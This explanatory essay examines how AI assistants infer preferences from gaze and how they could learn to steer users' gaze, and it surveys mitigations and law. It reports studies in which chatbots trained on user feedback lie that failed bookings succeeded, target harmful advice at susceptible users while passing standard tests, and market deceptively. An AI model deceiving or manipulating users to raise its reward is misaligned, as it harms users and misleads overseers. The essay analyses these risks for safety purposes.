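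Suppose the chocolate satisfies a shopper 80% of the time and the nuts 40%. The shopper registers 90% of good experiences as good, but also 30% of bad ones. To this shopper, the chocolate will seem good

0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 78%

of the time, and the nuts 54%. The shopper will behave exactly like an unbiased person whom the chocolate really does satisfy 78% of the time and the nuts 54%, provided that both start with the same beliefs. Biechy and colleagues prove that no analysis of the picks can tell these two people apart. In their simulations, three methods of classifying users were right about 50% of the time, even with 800 picks per user.

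Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which people discount bad experiences with an option they already believe is good. Making the option fail repeatedly can help an observer detect this bias, because an unbiased user gives up on the option while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, this separated the two types almost completely after 16 forced failures, or after 27 rounds if the user could choose freely. They acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and they think systems should never fabricate outcomes. They leave open whether watching users without intervening could reveal confirmation bias.

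These proofs don't cover gaze, but the equal-snacks example has the same structure, since a biased shopper and an unbiased one with different values make the same choices. The gaze problem is worse in one way, because a bias towards the left can reverse the ranking of two snacks. The shopper who misjudges 30% of bad experiences still ranks the chocolate above the nuts, because that bias applies equally to both.

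However, the assistant can intervene much more gently by swapping two snacks. The swap doesn't require anyone to have a bad experience, and it reveals a position effect that no recording of a fixed shelf could.

An assistant that can't intervene has to rely on assumptions. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2021) assume that adding alternatives never makes people more likely to consider an existing option. Suppose a shopper takes the raisins on 20% of trips when the only alternative is nuts, but on 30% when there is also chocolate. They must have considered the raisins on at least 30% of trips with three snacks, and so, by the assumption, on at least 30% of trips with two. This means that on at least 10% of trips with two snacks, they considered the raisins but took the nuts. If the shopper always takes the best snack they consider, they prefer the nuts to the raisins.

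This reasoning works without an eye tracker, but it often leaves several rankings possible. In a travel experiment, Cattaneo and colleagues found that the preferences they inferred closely matched participants' own rankings.

### Asking the person

The assistant could also ask the shopper which snack they prefer. This assumes that the shopper knows and that the question doesn't bring back the same bias. Showing the snacks side by side might bring it back, so it would be better to ask aloud or show them one at a time. The answer may also depend on the wording, as it did when people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

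The assistant should ask about preferences when its estimate depends on an assumption it can't check, since constant questions would be annoying. Suppose chocolate always sits to the left of nuts, and a shopper takes the chocolate on 60% of trips and gives it 60% of their gaze. The two snacks have an average value of 5. With θ = 0.3, the assistant would conclude that the shopper values the nuts about 0.5 points more, but with θ = 0.86, it would conclude that they value the chocolate about 0.3 points more. Asking the shopper could settle which is right, even if watching more trips past the same shelf might not.

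## Assistants that steer the gaze they learn from

Suppose the shopper's smart glasses also have a display in the lenses, and the assistant can use it to put a faint glow around one snack on the shelf. Until now, the assistant has learned from where the shopper looks on a shelf that someone else arranged. With the glow, it changes what the shopper sees and then learns from where they look. This is gaze steering, meaning any change to a display or its timing, intended or not, that moves a person's gaze.

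The argument that this is risky has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The assistant can move the shopper's gaze by changing the display.
2. Gaze feeds into its estimate of what the shopper prefers, or into the reward that trains it.
3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises that reward.
4. So the assistant may come to steer gaze without serving the shopper any better.

An assistant can steer a shopper's gaze and still recommend the right snack. Suppose its reward is the share of the shopper's gaze that goes to the snack it recommends, and without a glow the nuts get 55% and the chocolate 45%. If a glow adds 10 points to either snack, the assistant gets the most reward (65%) by recommending the nuts and making them glow, and the nuts are what the shopper likes better. But if the glow stands out more against the chocolate's dark wrapper and adds 25 points there, recommending the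 chocolate gets 70%. Training would then favour the snack whose glow draws more gaze over the one the shopper likes better.

### Planning, drift and profit

An assistant might steer gaze as part of a plan. A capable system could infer that a glow draws the shopper's eyes to the chocolate, and use the glow to sell it. Investigators would look for evidence of the plan, for example in the reasoning a language model writes before it acts.

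Steering can also emerge without anyone intending or noticing it. Training that tries many display settings and keeps the ones that score well will keep the glow if the glow scores well.

Or the assistant's owner may want it to steer users' gaze. A snack maker could pay for the glow, much as brands pay supermarkets for good shelf space. Designs that push users into things they didn't mean to do are known as dark patterns. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists language that subtly steers people towards particular choices as one of the dark patterns of chatbots. Paid steering needs no learning, so the evidence would be in contracts and company documents.

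These origins can mix. An advertising company might reward its assistant for looks at sponsored snacks, and the assistant might learn to use the glow during training. A plan may also matter less than it seems. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) count an AI agent's influence on something as intentional if the agent has an incentive to influence it and does so. A developer can check for an incentive by examining what the training rewards, without interpreting the system's reasoning.

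### A loop that confirms its own guess

An assistant can go wrong in this way even if nothing rewards it for attracting gaze. Take a shopper who likes chocolate and nuts equally. The assistant puts the glow around whichever snack it thinks the shopper prefers, and tosses a coin if it can't tell. The snack with the glow gets 60% of the shopper's gaze, whichever it is. After each trip, the assistant moves its estimate of the shopper's preference for chocolate halfway to the chocolate's observed gaze share:

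new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (observed share − old estimate)

If the coin toss selects the chocolate, the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, and settles at 0.60. If it selects the nuts, the estimate falls to 0.45, 0.425 and 0.4125, and settles at 0.40. One coin toss can therefore give two shoppers with identical tastes opposite profiles, and every further trip seems to confirm them.

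Occasional random highlighting exposes the error. Suppose that on one trip in five the assistant ignores its estimate and tosses the coin again to decide which snack to highlight. On those trips, the chocolate gets 60% of the gaze when it has the glow and 40% when the nuts do. The average is 50%, which correctly indicates no preference, and the 20-point difference measures the effect of the glow. A shopper who preferred chocolate might give it 65% with the glow and 45% without, for an average of 55%.

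The assistant has to analyse the random trips separately. If it pools them with the others, the chocolate has the glow on 90% of all trips, and its average share is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

which hardly differs from the wrong answer. Random highlighting also takes time. If the chocolate's share varies by about 15 points from one trip to the next for other reasons, 16 random trips give an average with a standard error of just under 4 points. That is enough to tell 50% from 60%, but at one random trip in five it takes 80 trips. On about eight of them, the glow will be on the snack that the assistant ranks lower.

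### How far a display can move gaze

The 60% in the loop is an assumption, but there is good evidence that displays influence where people look. Orquin, Lahm and Stojić (2021), in *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making*, combined 122 effect sizes from eye-tracking studies of decisions. To check the results, they repeated the analysis with only the most precise tenth of the studies.

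| Influence on attention | Correlation, all studies | Correlation, most precise studies |
|---|---|---|
| More central position | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Larger surface | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Fewer competing items | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Standing out visually | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Being preferred | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Task instructions | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Being the option finally chosen | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Position and size matter about as much as preference in the full set of studies, and more in the most precise ones. Publication bias may explain some of this difference, since the team found it mainly affected the last three rows. A glow makes a snack stand out, and standing out has the weakest effect of the four visual factors. An app that orders a list and sets the size of each picture controls position and size, which have stronger effects.

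An assistant can also steer gaze by leaving out competing options. Orquin and colleagues' *Supplemental Appendix* separates studies that varied the number of options from those that varied the amount of information about each option. The correlation was 0.50 for the number of options and 0.14 for the amount of information, though each figure comes from only six or seven results.

The appendix also lists a 2017 study by Gidlöf and colleagues, in which 260 people wore eye-tracking glasses in a situation much like the shopper's. Before correction for measurement error, attention correlated at 0.52 with central position and 0.46 with size, but only 0.10 with preference and 0.02 with standing out. If an assistant in a pair of glasses is used in similar conditions, where the shopper looks will depend much more on where a snack is than on whether the shopper likes it.

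AI image generators can now make images designed to draw viewers' gaze to chosen places. In *GazeFusion*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the image generator Stable Diffusion a map of where viewers should look, along with the usual text prompt. They trained the system on about 282,000 photographs, using gaze-prediction software to make a map for each one. An eye tracker then recorded 20 people looking freely at 150 generated images for five seconds each. The correlation between where they looked and the intended pattern was 0.78 for GazeFusion, compared with 0.47 for a generator that received boxes showing where to place objects and 0.21 for one that received only text.

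The text-only generator was bound to do badly because it had no information about the target. The target maps also came from real photographs, so the test shows that the method can reproduce natural patterns of attention, but not that it can direct people's gaze to any chosen place. However, Zhang and colleagues give examples in which the layout stays fixed and only colour and contrast change, and they suggest using the method to keep attention away from unwanted areas.

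*Amplify What You Gaze At* (Dang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that needs no map. The user names an object, and the software adds markers to the prompt that make that object stand out and the others less noticeable. Training took about two hours on one graphics processor. The researchers asked 26 people to compare 17 of the resulting images with images from the best competing method, and 68.8% of the votes favoured the new method for making the object stand out. The researchers did not track anyone's eyes. Their automatic measure of success used the same gaze-prediction software that had labelled the training images, so part of the measured improvement could reflect that software's quirks. The paper names advertising as a possible use.

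Other researchers are developing cues that people don't notice. *ChromaGazer* (2024) guides gaze with imperceptible colour vibration, and *Imperceptible Gaze Guidance Through Ocularity in Virtual Reality* (2024) uses differences between what the two eyes receive. Shoppers who don't notice a cue have no reason to make allowances for it or switch it off, as they could with a visible glow.

### When changing people raises the score

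A system that predicts what people will click on or look at can raise its score by predicting better or by making people easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems whose behaviour changes the data they receive later. Such a change isn't always bad, since a collision alarm that prevents crashes also changes its own data. The change becomes a problem when a developer wants better predictions but the system makes people more predictable instead.

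One might expect to avoid this by training a system only on its immediate score. Krueger and colleagues tested that idea with a small game, in which a program decides each round whether to invest:

reward = (1 if it invested last round) − (½ if it invests now) − ½

Investing loses half a point now and gains one point next round. A program that learns only from the current round should never invest, and with the simplest training methods, programs almost always learned not to. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. With this selection, large groups often learned to invest, although each program still learned only from the current round. Programs that kept investing gained a point each round from their previous investment, so they tended to survive the selection.

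Q-learning, another common training method, produced persistent investing in three of five runs without extra selection. A program that usually repeats its last action tends to collect a return when it invests, so investing can look good even for the current round.

An assistant trained on one shopping trip at a time could be in a similar position. Its developer may try several versions and keep the ones that score best each month. If a glow around the chocolate today makes the shopper's gaze easier to predict next week, this monthly selection could favour the glow even though no version's training does. This extrapolates from a very simple game, but companies commonly choose between product versions by their scores.

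Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and satisfied users came back more often. Selecting between copies of the recommender produced accurate ones sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. The greater change in interests appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%, so a weak system could look safe in testing and develop the problem as it improved. Because the researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, their result shows that training can exploit such influence, but not how easily news changes real readers.

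*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that change what people want. It adapts a standard model for training AI agents so that the person's way of scoring outcomes can change over time and the AI's actions can affect it. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. His total score is positive after three steps, so an AI trained to maximise the total over three or more steps would convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

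A shorter time horizon would prevent this, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait brings immediate clicks and loses users' trust only later, so a system that looks just one step ahead is rewarded for using it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Scoring everything by what the person wants at the end leaves the AI free to change those wants, while scoring by what they wanted at the start can lock in wishes they would have outgrown. One of the team's own proposals allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI, and in some of their examples the AI can meet that condition only by doing nothing.

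The feedback loop produces errors even if the shopper's tastes never change, because the glow distorts gaze as a measure of what they want. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that looking longer creates lasting preferences, for which the evidence is weak.

### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

The best evidence about what happens when an assistant is trained on rewards it can influence people to give comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over repeated rounds to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. The chatbot already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, a flight-booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users reacted badly when told of an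 error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and gave them harmful advice while behaving normally with everyone else. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

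Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

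The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also used simulated audiences. When El and Zou trained models to compete for customers, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing.

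*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a chatbot already in public use. The team built models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These predictions agreed well with a reward model trained on people's preferences, but the team judged them too easy to exploit as a direct training target. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and goodbyes, which rewarded flattery. The team used the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

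No published experiment appears to show that a system trained on gaze data learns to steer people's gaze to raise its reward. The image generators above direct attention because their developers trained them to. The reward models from earlier sections learn from recorded or predicted gaze, but in those experiments they could not change the display in response. The argument's conclusion is therefore a prediction from related cases.

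Researchers could test this fairly easily by collecting people's ratings of a set of snacks, letting an assistant control the glow, and rewarding it for the share of gaze that its recommended snack receives. If the assistant used the glow more and more but its recommendations didn't match the ratings any better, it would have learned to steer people's gaze.

Gaze may be easier to exploit than ratings because people have less control over it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open something but stay with it on impulse. Suppose a user watches tempting videos for 10 minutes each and the ones they really want for 4. A recommender that maximises viewing time will switch to the wanted videos only if the user refuses the tempting ones more than 60% of the time, which brings their average viewing time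 below 4 minutes per offer. Users who don't plan far enough ahead won't find that worth the trouble, and the recommender ends up shaping their behaviour instead. Users can at least decide to refuse a video, whereas a shopper steering an assistant by gaze would have to avoid glancing at something designed to catch the eye.

### Small effects, repeated

One objection is that this hardly matters, because controlling gaze changes few choices. If a glow raised the highlighted snack's share of close choices from 50% to 53.3% (the overall figure in an early version of *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*), a shopper who made 250 such choices a year would take that snack about 133 times instead of 125, and would lose nothing if they liked both snacks equally.

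That is a good reply to someone worried about a single shopper's snacks, but it is less convincing for a company with a million such shoppers. If each makes one close choice a day, the glow moves about 33,000 purchases a day towards whichever product the company favours. Chance variations between shoppers mostly cancel out, but the glow's effect adds up because it always favours the same product. The makers of the other snacks bear most of the loss.

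The 53.3% also describes choices. Displays can affect gaze much more than they affect choices, and if an assistant learns from gaze, its estimates reflect the larger effect. In the loop, the assistant's estimate was wrong by 10 points even though the shopper's choices may hardly have changed.

Repetition alone doesn't make the error grow. With a fixed glow, the estimate stops at 0.60 however many trips follow. The result can be different if the display responds to the estimate, for example by making a snack's picture larger the more the assistant thinks the shopper prefers it. Suppose that

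observed share = 0.5 + k × (estimate − 0.5)

where k measures how strongly the display and the shopper's eyes respond together. If the assistant again moves halfway to the observed share, each round multiplies its error by (1 + k) / 2. Say the estimate happens to start at 0.52 for a shopper with no preference. If k is 0.5, the estimate falls back to 0.501 after ten rounds. If k is 1.5, it reaches 0.69 and keeps rising until the picture can't get any bigger.

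So a small initial error can disappear if k is below 1, or become a firm but false profile if k is above 1. No study appears to have measured k for a real assistant, and without it, the size of the effect in one-off experiments can't tell us which outcome to expect.

Averages can also hide people who are easier to influence. Smith and Krajbich found that gaze and choice are more closely linked in some people than in others, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out 2% of its users. An assistant that adjusts the display for each person could steer mainly those who respond most, and its average effect might then look negligible.

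### Giving no credit for influence

Farquhar and colleagues propose to stop rewarding the influence. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be like, as with people's preferences. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part were in the state it would have reached under a default action.

In their illustration, a person is blocking an agent's shortest route to a melting ice cream. With an ordinary objective, the agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points, because the long way round earns only 1. With the new objective, the short route is scored as if the person were still in the way, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long way round.

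The shopper's gaze could be the delicate part for the assistant. The assistant's score for recommending an item would then be the share of gaze that item would have had on a plain display. In the dark-wrapper example, the score is 55% for the nuts and 45% for the chocolate, so the assistant recommends the nuts, and the glow does not raise its score.

The difficulty is working out what the shopper would have looked at on a plain display. Someone first has to decide what counts as plain, since any arrangement puts some items on the left or at the top. A random arrangement is a reasonable choice. Trips with random highlighting can then show how one display affects gaze on that trip. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that when influence builds up over many steps, experiments generally can't isolate the necessary effects without further assumptions.

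Removing the incentive doesn't remove the influence either. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the method slowed the change in users' interests but did not stop it. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some change. The method added less than 15% to training time and did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, but it is safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. That seems plausible for snacks but would be harder to defend for political news.

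### Separating, checking and asking

A developer could use separate systems to arrange the display and learn from gaze, giving the first no access to gaze data and the second no control of the display. The display would then adapt less well to each person. The separation could also fail if the developer tests the two systems together and keeps the highest-scoring pair, because that selection connects them again.

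Krueger and colleagues tried rotating programs among copies of the same environment, so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation. Doing the same with personal assistants would mean constantly moving each version of the software to different shoppers, which would make it harder to learn about any one of them.

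Another safeguard is to compare the assistant's estimate with choices the shopper makes later without prompting, such as a spoken order from home. If the estimate for chocolate is 0.60 but the shopper orders it half the time, something is wrong. This check is slow, because telling 50% from 60% with reasonable confidence takes around 100 orders. It would also miss steering that had a lasting effect. Cue-approach training can change choices for months, and if a display did the same, the later orders would seem to confirm the assistant's estimate.

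In Shirali's model, giving users a way to signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead they have to plan to get the recommendations they want. An easier safeguard for the glasses could be a button that means "I looked, but don't learn from it". The shopper would have to notice the glow first, so the button wouldn't help with hidden cues.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, is more optimistic about personalisation in general. She lists manipulation and value lock-in among its risks, but thinks developers can manage them by adapting models to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. Limits on harmful content would not stop the loop, because no single display in it is harmful. The limits would also have to cover how the assistant learns.

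### Withholding gaze from apps

The company that makes a headset can also keep gaze data away from apps. On Apple's Vision Pro, the operating system highlights the button or link that the wearer is looking at. The app receives only what the wearer selects, usually by tapping two fingers together, so it can't build a profile from idle glances.

Withholding gaze data from apps also prevents harmless uses, such as working out what a wearer means by "this". A platform could allow some of these uses by giving an app the name of one object when the wearer asks about it. Apps still arrange their own displays and learn from selections, so a weaker version of the loop remains. A rule for apps also doesn't restrict the company that runs the operating system.

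Keeping gaze data private also makes steering harder to detect, since an auditor would need to know what the assistant displayed and where people looked. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 30 experts, describes this conflict for AI agents in general: the logs that make a system accountable can become a form of surveillance. It suggests giving different people access to different parts of the record. To check whether the glow steers gaze, an auditor might need only each snack's average share of gaze on the random trips, with and without the glow.

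### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. For a system to fall under it, several things must be true:

- It uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
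- This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A visible glow that moves a shopper from nuts to chocolate almost certainly falls outside the ban, because the harm is trivial. An imperceptible colour vibration could count as subliminal, but the ban would apply only if it led to significant harm, for example by steering someone with a gambling problem towards a betting app. Because the ban includes the words "or the effect", a company can't escape it just by showing that it didn't aim to distort behaviour, which matters when the steering emerges from training. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 also list misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss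 another, as an example of a subliminal technique. But according to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation, so a lot of paid highlighting could still be allowed.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It deals mainly with devices that record or influence the nervous system, but it also covers other data from the body, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. An assistant that infers what a shopper wants from where they look uses eye movements this way, even if it never steers their gaze. But the recommendation isn't legally binding, so it will protect the shopper only where governments put it into law.
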